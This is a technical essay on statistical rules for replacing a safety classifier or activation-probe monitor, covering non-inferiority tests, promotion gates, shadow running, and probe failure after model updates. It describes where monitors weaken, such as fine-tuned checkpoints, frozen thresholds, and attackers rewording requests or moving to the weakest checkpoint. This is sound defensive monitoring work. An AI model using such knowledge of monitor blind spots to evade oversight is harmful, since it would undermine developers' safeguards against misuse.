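All of these versions assume that the items are independent, which safety test sets often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 harmful items are 100 requests in ten wordings each, and each classifier gives the same verdict on all ten wordings of a request. The 30 introduced errors then come from three requests and the 50 repaired errors from five, and counting requests instead of items lowers χ² from 5.0 to 0.5. That is the extreme case, but Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

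### Better, or not much worse

McNemar's test starts from the assumption that the two classifiers are equally good and looks for evidence against it. Medical researchers call a trial with this design a superiority trial. A non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. As Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain, a single confidence interval for the new result minus the old one can answer both questions:

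- The new treatment is superior if the lower end of the interval is above zero.
- It is non-inferior if the lower end is above minus the margin.

Suppose a cheaper challenger is tested on 1,000 harmful items. It misses 40 that the current classifier catches, but catches another 40 that the current classifier misses. Recall is unchanged, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +1.8 points. The challenger passes if the margin is two points and fails if it is one. With 4,000 harmful items and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would shrink to about ±0.9 points, and the challenger would also pass with a one-point margin.

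Either test puts the burden of proof on the challenger, because a small test set gives a wide interval and the incumbent stays. The burden shifts to the incumbent if the developer promotes any challenger that isn't significantly worse. Suppose that, among 100 harmful items, a challenger misses seven that the incumbent caught and catches two that the incumbent missed. Its recall is five points lower, but χ² is only 2.8, so the difference isn't statistically significant and the developer would promote the challenger. A smaller test set makes such a rule easier to pass. Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the claim rested on a failure to find a significant difference.

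A non-inferiority test makes sense when the challenger has some other advantage. Anthropic's probe-based system refused 0.014 percentage points more traffic than the version without a probe, but needed far less computation. It could not pass a superiority test on refusals, but it might pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.02 percentage points if the measurements were precise enough.

*baymedr*, a paper on statistical software for such trials, points out that the margin has to be chosen without looking at the results. Otherwise a developer could set it just wide enough for the challenger to pass. Drug researchers often set the margin so that the new drug keeps some fraction, such as 50% or 75%, of the old drug's benefit over a placebo. That convention would be far too lax for a safety classifier. The equivalent of a placebo is having no classifier, which catches nothing, so keeping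 75% of the incumbent's benefit would let recall fall from 90% to about 68%.

Schumi and Wittes also warn that carelessness in a trial makes a finding of non-inferiority more likely. If a mix-up gives both groups the same blend of treatments, a superiority trial will probably find no difference and fail, but a non-inferiority trial will probably succeed. Similarly, if a bug in a classifier test sends half of the challenger's items to the incumbent, the measured loss of recall will be about half the real one. A test set of obvious attacks that any classifier would catch also understates the loss. One safeguard is to run a deliberately weakened classifier through the same test and check that it fails.

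With a very large test set, a challenger can be shown to be both non-inferior to the current classifier and worse than it. If the margin is one point and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to −0.2 points, the loss is statistically significant but smaller than the margin. The developer should decide beforehand whether to promote such a challenger, and what benefits it would need to have to offset the loss.

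### Errors too rare to measure

The most serious errors may not appear in a test. Suppose a challenger catches all 300 requests for help with chemical weapons in a test set. If its true miss rate on such requests were *p*, it would catch all *n* of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 requests this is 1%, so a perfect score is still compatible with missing one request in 100. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000, the challenger would need a perfect score on 30,000 independent requests. Few developers could write that many distinct requests of the most serious kind.

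Small counts also weaken comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break their final system, and five in 569,000 attempts on the version without a probe. The final system's rate is lower, at 0.005 per thousand attempts against 0.009. But if the two systems were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about half the time. The same calculation for the last-generation system, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, gives about one time in seven. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, but attackers try variations of the same idea, so the real uncertainty is larger. These counts alone are weak evidence that the final system is the hardest to break, though it may well be.

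### Gates for replacing an intrusion detector

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed study of promotion rules for network security classifiers, which label network flows (records of connections between computers) as harmless or as attacks. Operators commonly retrain these classifiers after a drift alarm, a statistical signal that recent traffic no longer resembles earlier traffic.

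Fernández-Barrios and colleagues separate the alarm from the three steps that follow it. The operator trains a challenger and proposes it as a replacement. Validation compares the challenger with the incumbent on labelled traffic, and promotion puts it into service. An alarm is a reason to train a challenger, but it isn't evidence that the challenger is better. Across 250 alarms in their simulations, the strength of the alarm had almost no correlation with the benefit of replacing the incumbent. The incumbent's recent loss of accuracy predicted that benefit much better, with correlations of about 0.7 in absolute value, perhaps because a failing classifier leaves more room for improvement. Sandoval and Topcu propose an alarm for safety classifiers that needs no labels, and it presumably has the same limitation.

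The study measures the benefit of a replacement in balanced accuracy (BA), the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the classifier passes. The value of a replacement is the challenger's average lead over the periods of traffic that follow:

V = Σ wₖ × [BA(challenger, period k) − BA(incumbent, period k)]

The weights wₖ add up to one. The operator doesn't know V when making the decision, so they estimate the current difference from a small labelled sample, usually 32 flows, half of them attacks. A gate is a rule for turning that sample into a decision. For each flow, let d be +1 if only the challenger is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise.

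| Gate | Promotes the challenger when |
|---|---|
| Point | BA(challenger) ≥ BA(incumbent) on the sample |
| Strict | BA(challenger) > BA(incumbent) on the sample |
| McNemar | a one-sided exact McNemar test gives a probability of 5% or less |
| Confidence sequence | the lower bound on the average of d rises above zero |

A single flow changes balanced accuracy on this sample by about three points, and the point gate promotes the challenger when the two classifiers tie. In the study's original set-up, 23% of the challengers that the point gate promoted had negative value. The McNemar gate requires much more evidence. A challenger that loses no disagreements must win at least five to replace the incumbent, because four wins to none would happen by chance with a probability of 1/16, or 6.3%.

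The confidence-sequence gate lets the operator check the results repeatedly as labels come in. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. An operator who checks after every 16 flows and stops as soon as the result looks good is more likely to be misled by chance. A confidence sequence is wider so that it remains valid at every check. One version works like a series of bets on the challenger, starting with one unit of money. If the challenger is no better than the incumbent, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches ten units is at most 10%. The gate promotes the challenger only if the total reaches ten units.

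The most elaborate gate in the study can promote the challenger, reject it or defer the decision. It keeps separate bounds for attacks and harmless flows, so that neither can go unmeasured. It promotes when the average of the two lower bounds is above zero and rejects when the average of the two upper bounds is below zero. Otherwise it defers, and the operator collects more labels from later traffic, up to a limit. Meanwhile, the incumbent stays in service and no new proposals are considered. An operator who expects many proposals can divide a single allowance for error among them.

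For a single proposal, the guarantee is

Pr(the lower bound ever rises above zero, if the challenger is no better) ≤ α

where α is the error rate that the operator has chosen. This limits the risk of wrongly concluding that the challenger is better on traffic like the labelled sample. It doesn't limit the risk that the challenger does worse on future traffic, and it offers no protection if an attacker has tampered with the sample. The proof also requires that the challenger have no expected advantage on any flow, given the flows before it. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues haven't proved that their way of sampling fixed numbers of attacks and harmless flows meets this condition.

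Balanced accuracy can also improve while recall falls, so Fernández-Barrios and colleagues applied non-inferiority margins of one point for recall and half a point for false-positive rate. In one comparison, the strict gate improved balanced accuracy, but attack recall fell by 0.99 points and the lower bound for that change was outside the one-point margin. They therefore don't count the result as a security improvement.

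### Whether the challenger had a fair chance

The original set-up handicapped the challenger in two ways. It had 512 training flows of each class, while the incumbent had 2,000. It also had to use the incumbent's preprocessing, which rescales and compresses the raw data and had been fitted to older traffic. In one test with gradually changing traffic from ToN-IoT, a public dataset, promoting every challenger lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points compared with never replacing the incumbent. On the same traffic, promoting every challenger raised it by 1.03 points when each had its own preprocessing.

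The smaller training set still caused harm when the traffic wasn't changing. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, compared with never replacing the incumbent.

| Policy and training flows per class | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote every challenger, 512 | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| Point gate, 512 | −0.73 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Strict gate, 512 | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
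| Promote every challenger, 2,000 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The strict gate avoided most of the loss by promoting very few challengers. When the challenger and the incumbent were trained on equal amounts of data, there was no detectable loss to avoid, and neither gate added a detectable average benefit. This is unsurprising because a challenger trained on the same amount of data from the same source is nearly a copy of the incumbent.

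The test with changing traffic was therefore more informative. In that test, raising the training data from 512 to 2,000 flows per class improved balanced accuracy by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points on the three datasets. An earlier run gave larger gains on two of them, including 1.00 point on ToN-IoT, but an audit then found identical records in the training and evaluation data. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Recall hardly changed, and on UNSW-NB15 it fell from 97.86% to 97.51%. Once the challengers had equal training data, the gates again had no detectable average benefit, and the strict gate made results slightly worse on UNSW-NB15.

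These results favour fixing a badly built challenger over relying on a gate to reject it, although the larger training set needed 2,976 more labels per proposal, while the gate needed 32. A safety classifier could have comparable handicaps, such as a training set with few examples of one kind of harm, or a threshold copied from the incumbent that doesn't suit the challenger's scores. Correcting those before the comparison gives the new design a fair chance. The version that goes into service must then be the one that passed, because any handicaps it still has will affect users.

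### The case for and against strict gates

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also replayed real network traffic in its original order. Promoting every challenger did at least as well overall as never replacing the incumbent in all 13 replays. In one replay, the incumbent's balanced accuracy had fallen to 51.8%, barely better than guessing. Promoting every challenger raised it by 35.3 points and the strict gate raised it by 28.8, but the gate that can defer raised it by only 0.9 because it kept the failing classifier in service while waiting for proof.

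The strict gate did better where the incumbent was still working well. In a replay where the incumbent scored 82.9%, the strict gate gained 11.1 points, compared with 8.4 for promoting every challenger. This difference is only suggestive, and in another replay with an incumbent that worked well, the gates did slightly worse than promoting every challenger. A strict gate therefore seems most useful when the incumbent works well and the challenger's quality is in doubt, and most harmful when the incumbent is already failing.

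Average results are also a poor guide to occasional disasters. In one block of the original set-up, seven of 30 simulated streams lost more than ten points because a promoted challenger sometimes collapsed. The gates that required statistical evidence made no harmful promotion among the 506 that the study could evaluate, while 39% of promotions were harmful when every challenger was promoted. Many of those 506 promotions came from the same simulated streams, and Fernández-Barrios and colleagues warn against treating them as independent trials. The rule of three, which assumes independence, therefore can't be used to conclude that the harmful share is below 0.6%.

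It is uncertain how far these results carry over to safety classifiers. The main experiments used a small classifier with eight input features, and on two of the datasets it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of harmless traffic. The study also assumed that nobody was manipulating the training data, the alarms or the labelled samples. A developer who fears one catastrophic miss may reasonably accept a gate that lowers average accuracy. The finding most likely to transfer seems to be that the same gate can look valuable or useless depending on how the challenger was built.

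### Running the challenger in shadow

Shadow running, in which the challenger scores live traffic without acting on it, shows how often it would flag real users. A month of production traffic measures that rate far more precisely than a small test can. Anthropic estimated its original classifiers' extra refusals from 5,000 sampled conversations. It found a rate of 0.38%, or about 19 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly have been between 0.2% and 0.6%.

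Live traffic also contains cases nobody thought to test. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for fabricated content from an AI agent system. On its first day in shadow, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources repeated for legitimate reasons. Its developers fixed the fault the same day, before it could affect any decisions. The monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. That is good evidence against frequent false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught a real fabrication, because there may not have been any. In a separate offline test, it caught six of six fabrications, but a monitor that misses more than a third of them could still do that by luck.

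Missed harms are hard to find in shadow mode because they are rare and nobody has labelled the traffic. Suppose the classifiers in the running example score a million live items, of which 1,000 are harmful. To find the 30 harms that only the challenger misses, reviewers would have to search the 16,680 items that only the incumbent flags, nearly all of them harmless. The 50 harms that both classifiers miss are among about 962,000 items that neither flags, so reviewers would have to read roughly 19,000 at random to find one. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that inspecting flagged traffic first cut the work of finding attacks by a factor of five to eight, but that doesn't help with harm that neither classifier flags.

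The incumbent also affects what traffic reaches the challenger. If the incumbent stops a reply halfway, the challenger never scores the rest. Attackers who get blocked reword their requests until they get past the incumbent, and the challenger may catch many of these requests because nobody has yet tried to evade it. Its advantage could shrink once it is in service and attackers adapt to it instead. Cunningham and colleagues' month of shadow running therefore couldn't show how hard their system was to break. To test that, they had people attack it directly for an estimated 1,736 hours.

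## Performance on the worst checkpoint

In the running example, the 1,000 harmful items come from four checkpoints of the monitored model, 250 from each. The challenger misses 20 fewer of them in total, but it does much worse on one checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Incumbent misses | Challenger misses | Incumbent recall | Challenger recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 | 90% | 96.0% |
| B | 25 | 12 | 90% | 95.2% |
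| C | 25 | 14 | 90% | 94.4% |
| D | 25 | 44 | 90% | 82.4% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 90% | 92.0% |

On checkpoint D, the challenger catches five of the harms that the incumbent misses but adds 24 new misses, out of 30 across all checkpoints. If D is the model that the developer released last month, the switch would raise overall recall but increase missed harms on the newest product by 76%.

### Two kinds of checkpoint

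A developer replacing a classifier has to consider saved versions of both the classifier and the model it monitors. The monitored model has versions from successive stages of training. It may also have fine-tunes, which are copies trained further, and quantised copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely so that they cost less to run. A company may serve several of these versions at once. Good average performance across them doesn't protect people from harm through a version on which the classifier fails, and attackers who can choose a version will choose that one.

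As with the ImageNet networks, training runs of the classifier that differ only in their random seed (the number that sets the starting values) produce different errors. A design that does well on average over many runs may do badly in the run that goes into service.

Here, "checkpoint" means a version of the monitored model, and "training run" means a version of the classifier. The two need different treatment because a developer can discard a bad training run if testing reveals it, but the classifier has to work on every checkpoint that people use.

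### How updates break probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often routine updates to a monitored model break the probes that read its activations. The study used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained probes on each to detect four things: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse as opposed to safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to 12 kinds of updated model:

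- five quantised copies, each made by a different method
- three fine-tunes made with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged (one for general instructions, one for refusals and one for removing personal information)
- the same three fine-tunes with the add-on merged into the model
- one fine-tune made with QLoRA, which trains the add-on on top of a quantised model.

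For each combination, Duan read the activations at six depths in the model and trained five probes on different subsets of the data. This gave 2,880 planned cells, but only 2,520 were completed because three of the quantised copies weren't available for Gemma. A drop counts as large if AUC fell by at least 0.05, and a probe counts as unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
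|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantisation does little damage because it is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, whereas fine-tuning can rearrange the activations. A developer who tested mostly quantised copies could easily miss the damage from fine-tuning. For example, a probe with an AUC of 0.95 on each of five quantised copies and 0.69 on one fine-tune would still average 0.91.

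The damage also depended on what the probe was trained to detect. Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. Some of the fine-tuning had directly changed how the models handled personal information, which may explain part of the 57%. But fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the probe that monitors it.

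Most of the damage was repairable. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 cells in a grid, 105 needed no repair and this method repaired the other 111. The test for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or raise the AUC above 0.70. Even so, the probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. In a separate check, retraining probes on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss. The updated models apparently still represented the information, but in a form that the old probe classified incorrectly. It may therefore be worth repairing and retesting a challenger that fails on one checkpoint before rejecting it.

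The study covers only two models, at most 1,000 examples per monitor, and high-stakes prompts written from templates. The 2,520 cells share models and prompts, so they are far from independent. They also include every depth tested, while a developer would normally choose the best one, where large drops may be rarer. The results also do not cover classifiers that read text.

### When only the threshold fails

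Duan judged staleness mainly by AUC, which ignores the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze the threshold along with the probe. They set it to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then made 18 comparisons across 16 public model updates. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 met Duan's criteria for a stale probe. But in ten comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in another it fell by more than half.

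That fall came with the update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. Recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level, so a developer who tracked only complaints about wrongful blocks would have thought the probe had improved. The largest change in the other direction doubled recall but raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%, which a check on recall alone would have missed. A worst-checkpoint rule therefore needs to cover both recall and the false-positive rate, measured at the threshold in use.

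Restoring a classifier's AUC may not correct its false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim mapped new activations to old ones, as Duan had, AUC held up, but the false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind of map and in 13 of 27 with another. Recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to target in all nine comparisons in their first phase and required no new labels.

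The paper also proposes a simple check for thresholds damaged by a model update. The developer reruns the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and uses the average and spread of their scores to estimate the new false-positive rate. Across different depths in the models, the check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on AUC caught only 2% of the same cases. The new check estimates only the false-positive rate, so measuring recall still requires labelled harmful items.

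### Training stages and unfamiliar models

A classifier may perform worst at an intermediate checkpoint. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on early versions of the open model OLMo3-7B and tested them on later ones. These probes predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, not whether a request is harmful, but like safety classifiers they have to work on a model that changes. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 on the final version. Its lowest AUC was 0.735, at step 400,000, the next version tested. Testing only the first and last versions would have missed this low point.

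The design of the probe made a large difference. The first probe was a small network that took input from every layer of the monitored model. A second design, which adapted the model's own weights with LoRA, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of one version of the model. As with the frozen thresholds, this affected the ranking of questions less than the level of the scores. The better probe's AUC fell only from 0.789 to 0.760, but it predicted that the damaged model would answer 46% of questions correctly when the true figure was 29%.

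Some probes are designed to keep working when the model changes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, represent each text by the distances between its activations and those of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Every model can process the same anchors, so a probe trained on these distances in one model can run on another. Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's set-up on two Qwen models and found that quantisation and fine-tuning degraded these probes less than standard ones.

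Probes transferred to entirely different models worked well on average but sometimes failed completely. In a test of predicting the correct answers to trick questions, transferred probes had an average AUC of 0.73. Most of the shortfall came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, on which every transferred probe was close to guessing. A probe trained on that model worked well, so the failure was in the transfer. In a test of safety monitoring, transferred probes averaged 0.86 on the original group of models but 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B. The last two figures are very uncertain because only 1% to 5% of the newer models' replies were unsafe. This is a problem for any worst-checkpoint rule, since the newest model may matter most and also have the fewest harmful outputs to test on.

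### Luck in training the classifier

Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random seeds and kept the run that did best on validation data, which was separate from the test data. They compared runs by a weighted average of error rates. Choosing the best validation run instead of the median run lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, though the median reduction was only 0.3. Changing the design lowered it far more, from 6.4% for the median run of a simple linear probe to 2.5% for the median run of the best design.

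Some designs varied much more from run to run than others, especially those that score a prompt by its most suspicious tokens instead of an average. For one design, the median run had a test error of 7.6%, the run chosen using validation data 4.5% and the best of the 100 runs 2.2%. For another, the chosen run was slightly worse than the median. Choosing a run this way can help a developer avoid bad runs, but it doesn't reliably identify the best one.

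A fair comparison gives both classifiers the same number of training runs. If the incumbent came from one run and the challenger is the best of 100, the challenger may win without having a better design. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants this one classifier and tests it on fresh data, but it does if they plan to retrain the design for each new model, because a new run may not do as well as the best of 100. If the design's results vary widely between runs, the developer will need either many runs each time or a test set large enough to identify the bad classifiers.

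### Three worst-checkpoint rules

Let I(k) be the incumbent's recall on checkpoint k and C(k) the challenger's. A developer who says that the challenger must do well on its worst checkpoint could mean any of three things:

| Rule | The challenger passes if |
|---|---|
| Floor rule | the lowest C(k) ≥ f |
| Minimum rule | the lowest C(k) ≥ the lowest I(k) |
| Margin rule | C(k) ≥ I(k) − m on every checkpoint |

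Here f is the lowest recall the developer will accept on any checkpoint, and m is a non-inferiority margin. The same rules apply to false-positive rates with the inequalities reversed.

The minimum rule and the margin rule can lead to different decisions. Suppose the incumbent's recall is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 on three checkpoints and the challenger's is 0.85 on all of them. The challenger passes the minimum rule because its lowest recall is 0.85 and the incumbent's is 0.80. It fails the margin rule for any margin below ten points because it loses ten points on the first checkpoint. Under the minimum rule, the developer can reduce protection on the best-covered checkpoints as long as the lowest recall rises. That may be reasonable if attackers can move freely to the weakest checkpoint, but it is harder to defend if each checkpoint serves different customers.

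A challenger can also pass the margin rule and fail the minimum rule. If its recalls were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.79, it would pass with a two-point margin even though the lowest recall had fallen. This can't happen with a margin of zero, because the challenger must then at least match the incumbent on every checkpoint, so its lowest recall can't be below the incumbent's lowest.

The floor rule doesn't compare the challenger with the incumbent. With a floor of 0.80, a developer would reject a challenger with a recall of 0.75 on some checkpoint and keep an incumbent with a recall of 0.60 on the same checkpoint. A floor makes more sense as a condition for running the monitored model at all than as the only condition for replacing its classifier.

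In the running example, the challenger's lowest recall is 82.4%, on checkpoint D. The challenger would pass a floor of 80% but fail one of 85%. It fails the minimum rule because the incumbent's lowest recall is 90%, and it fails the margin rule unless the margin is at least 7.6 points. The loss on D is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −11.7 to −3.5 points, and McNemar's test gives a statistic of 12.4, which is strong evidence even after allowing for D being the worst of four checkpoints.

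Machine-learning researchers use a similar measure called worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on whichever group of people or inputs it handles worst. For OpenAI's image classifier, worst-group recall is 61.3%, on abusive images tagged as showing Black children. A developer can send the same prompts to every checkpoint, so differences between checkpoints can't come from one having harder prompts. Comparisons between groups lack this advantage because different groups necessarily involve different images.

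### Why the lowest score is biased

The lowest of several measured recalls tends to be lower than the truth, because it usually belongs to a checkpoint that had bad luck in the test. Suppose a classifier's true recall is 0.90 on every checkpoint and the developer tests each with its own 250 harmful items. Each estimate then has a standard error of

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 250) = 0.019

The lowest of four such estimates is, on average, about 1.03 standard errors below the true value, and the lowest of 12 is about 1.63 below. The developer should therefore expect a minimum of about 0.88 over four checkpoints and 0.87 over 12. If the floor were 0.90, this classifier would have less than a 10% chance of meeting it on all four checkpoints.

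The bias grows as the developer divides the data more finely. If the test covers five kinds of harm on each of four checkpoints, there are 20 results to compare, each based on only 50 items. The expected minimum is then about 0.81, although the true recall is still 0.90 everywhere.

The minimum rule avoids some of this bias because it compares one minimum with another. The bias cancels only if the developer tests both classifiers on the same checkpoints with the same number of items. If the incumbent's minimum comes from an old report on four checkpoints and the challenger's from a new test on 12, the bias puts the challenger at a disadvantage of about one point. The bias is much smaller for a classifier with one checkpoint that is clearly worse than the rest, because luck then has little influence on which result is lowest.

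The margin rule has the same problem if the developer applies it directly to the measured differences. Suppose the two classifiers are equally good and disagree on 8% of harmful items, as in the running example. With 250 separate items per checkpoint and a two-point margin, chance alone would put the challenger outside the margin on at least one checkpoint about 37% of the time if there are four checkpoints, and 75% of the time if there are 12.

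Retesting the worst checkpoint on fresh items gives an unbiased estimate for that checkpoint. Using the same prompts on every checkpoint also reduces the bias, because a hard set of prompts then lowers every checkpoint's result.

### Testing every checkpoint

For evidence that the challenger is acceptable on every checkpoint, a developer can run a non-inferiority test on each one and promote the challenger only if it passes them all. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the developer is trying to show that the challenger is acceptable on all the checkpoints (an intersection) by rejecting the hypothesis that it is unacceptable on at least one (a union).

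Each test can be equally strict however many checkpoints there are, although running many tests usually means making each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. An unacceptable challenger is unacceptable on at least one checkpoint, and it can't be promoted without passing the test on that checkpoint. If each test has a 5% error rate, an unacceptable challenger is therefore promoted at most 5% of the time.

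Requiring a challenger to pass on every checkpoint reduces the test's power, which is the chance that a good challenger passes. If a good challenger has a 90% chance of passing on each of four checkpoints and the results are independent, its chance of passing on all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With 12 checkpoints it is 28%. Using the same prompts on every checkpoint makes the results more alike, so the true chance will usually be higher, but it can't exceed 90%.

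More test items can restore the power. For a challenger that is really as good as the incumbent, the number of harmful items needed on each checkpoint is roughly

n = (1.645 + z)² × d / m²

where d is the share of items on which the classifiers disagree, m is the margin and z depends on the chance of passing that the developer wants. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error rate. For a 90% chance on a single checkpoint, z is 1.28. With 8% disagreement and a two-point margin, the developer needs about 1,700 items. For a 90% chance of passing on all four checkpoints, z rises to 1.94 and the number to about 2,600 on each. A five-point margin would reduce that to about 410. With the example's 250 items and a two-point margin, an equally good challenger would pass on one checkpoint about 30% of the time and on all four about 1% of the time.

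Rejecting the challenger only if it is significantly worse on some checkpoint would take fewer items but, as before, would make a small test easier for a bad challenger to pass. Here, the rule can also reject good challengers. With a 5% error rate on each checkpoint, an equally good challenger would be rejected 19% of the time over four checkpoints and 46% over 12, unless the developer used a stricter significance threshold for each test.

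### Whether one checkpoint should have a veto

Under this approach, a poor result on one checkpoint can block a replacement, which can be hard to justify. Suppose the challenger is better on 11 checkpoints and worse on a twelfth, an old model that a handful of customers still use. Keeping the incumbent would mean missing more harm on the 11 checkpoints to avoid missing a small amount on the twelfth. The twelfth result might also be noise.

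One remedy is to weight checkpoints by use. If checkpoint D receives 5% of harmful requests and the other three share the rest equally, the challenger cuts the overall miss rate from 10% to 5.4%. If D receives 60%, the challenger raises it to 12.5%. The two classifiers have equal miss rates when D receives about 41%. A new model's share can pass that level soon after release, so the weights should reflect expected use over the period when the classifier will be in service. Attackers can also shift the weights by moving to D, so even a rarely used checkpoint needs a minimum standard unless nobody can reach it, in which case the developer can safely give it no weight.

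Retired checkpoints may also be worth testing if the monitored model changes often, because its past versions are the best available evidence of how a classifier will perform on the next one. If the classifier's performance collapses on a retired fine-tune, the same could happen on a future one, so the developer should find the cause before deciding that the failure doesn't matter. Whatever the purpose of the test, the developer must finalize the list of checkpoints before seeing the results, because otherwise it is too easy to declare a failing checkpoint obsolete.

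Another option is to average the recall of the worst few checkpoints instead of using the single lowest. If true recall is 0.90 on all of 12 checkpoints, the average of the lowest three results will be about 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the lowest alone, and it will vary less from test to test. But the average can hide a collapse on one checkpoint. Recalls of 0.60, 0.94 and 0.94 average 0.83, which would pass a threshold of 0.80, so the developer would also need a floor for single checkpoints. Near-duplicate checkpoints can also distort the average. In Duan's study, the cells with large drops under LoRA and merged LoRA overlapped by 98%, so if a developer included both versions of a fine-tune, the worst two checkpoints could be the same failure counted twice.

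If noise is the main worry, the developer can collect more data where the result is close. In the example, the challenger is already clearly better on checkpoints A, B and C and clearly worse on D, so the labelling budget would be better spent on a checkpoint with a measured loss of two points and a margin of three. Duan also trained a model to predict large drops before an update is tested, which could help the developer decide where to look first. When only 30% of cells could be rechecked, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods, although it was only slightly better than a lookup table on a monitored model that was not in its training data.

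The developer has to plan for this extra testing in advance. If a challenger that fails on one checkpoint is retested on fresh items, and only the second result counts, an unacceptable challenger has two chances to pass. With a 5% error rate per test, its chance of promotion rises to almost 10%. Using a confidence sequence over all the items collected so far avoids this. If D still fails, the developer could keep the incumbent for that checkpoint and promote the challenger on the others.

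## How grave the new errors are

The rules so far count every missed harm equally. On checkpoint D, the challenger misses 24 harms that the incumbent caught, and its recall would be the same whether users had asked for insults or for nerve agents. To account for that difference, a developer has to grade errors by severity, meaning the damage an error could do, and decide how many small errors are as bad as one grave error.

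### What makes a missed harm grave

The severity of a missed harm depends on how much damage could follow and whether anyone could undo it. A released pathogen is worse than a stolen password partly because the owner can change a password but nobody can recall a pathogen. Severity also depends on how much the answer would help an attacker. Despite its subject, a history of nerve agents gives an attacker little information that isn't already in libraries.

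Several recent grading scales measure mainly how much an answer helps. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), a judge model gives 5 to detailed, actionable instructions for wrongdoing and 2 to an answer that touches on a sensitive topic without giving any. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instructs its judge to ignore disclaimers when the harmful content is still present, and not to raise the score just because a topic is alarming. Both are sensible ways to measure whether an answer helps an attacker. But the top score on the first scale covers illegal acts in general, so detailed guides to shoplifting and to bomb-making could both get 5. A promotion rule must also account for the damage an answer could do.

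A developer might use a scale like this one, constructed for the running example:

| Grade | Possible damage | Chance of undoing it | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | Many deaths, or something comparable | None | Substantial and hard to find elsewhere |
| Serious | Lasting harm to a few people, or large losses | Partial | Usable instructions |
| Minor | Offence or small losses | Good | Little more than a web search gives |

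Some items will fit different grades in different columns, so the developer needs a rule for those. One option is to grade by damage, then lower the grade by one if the answer adds little to what is already public. Reviewers won't always agree on how to apply the scale.

An error's severity grade also depends on the model that answers the request. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else". If a weaker model answered the same request, the classifier's miss would matter less. A developer therefore has to regrade the test items when the monitored model becomes more capable, even if neither classifier has changed.

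### What a wrongful block costs

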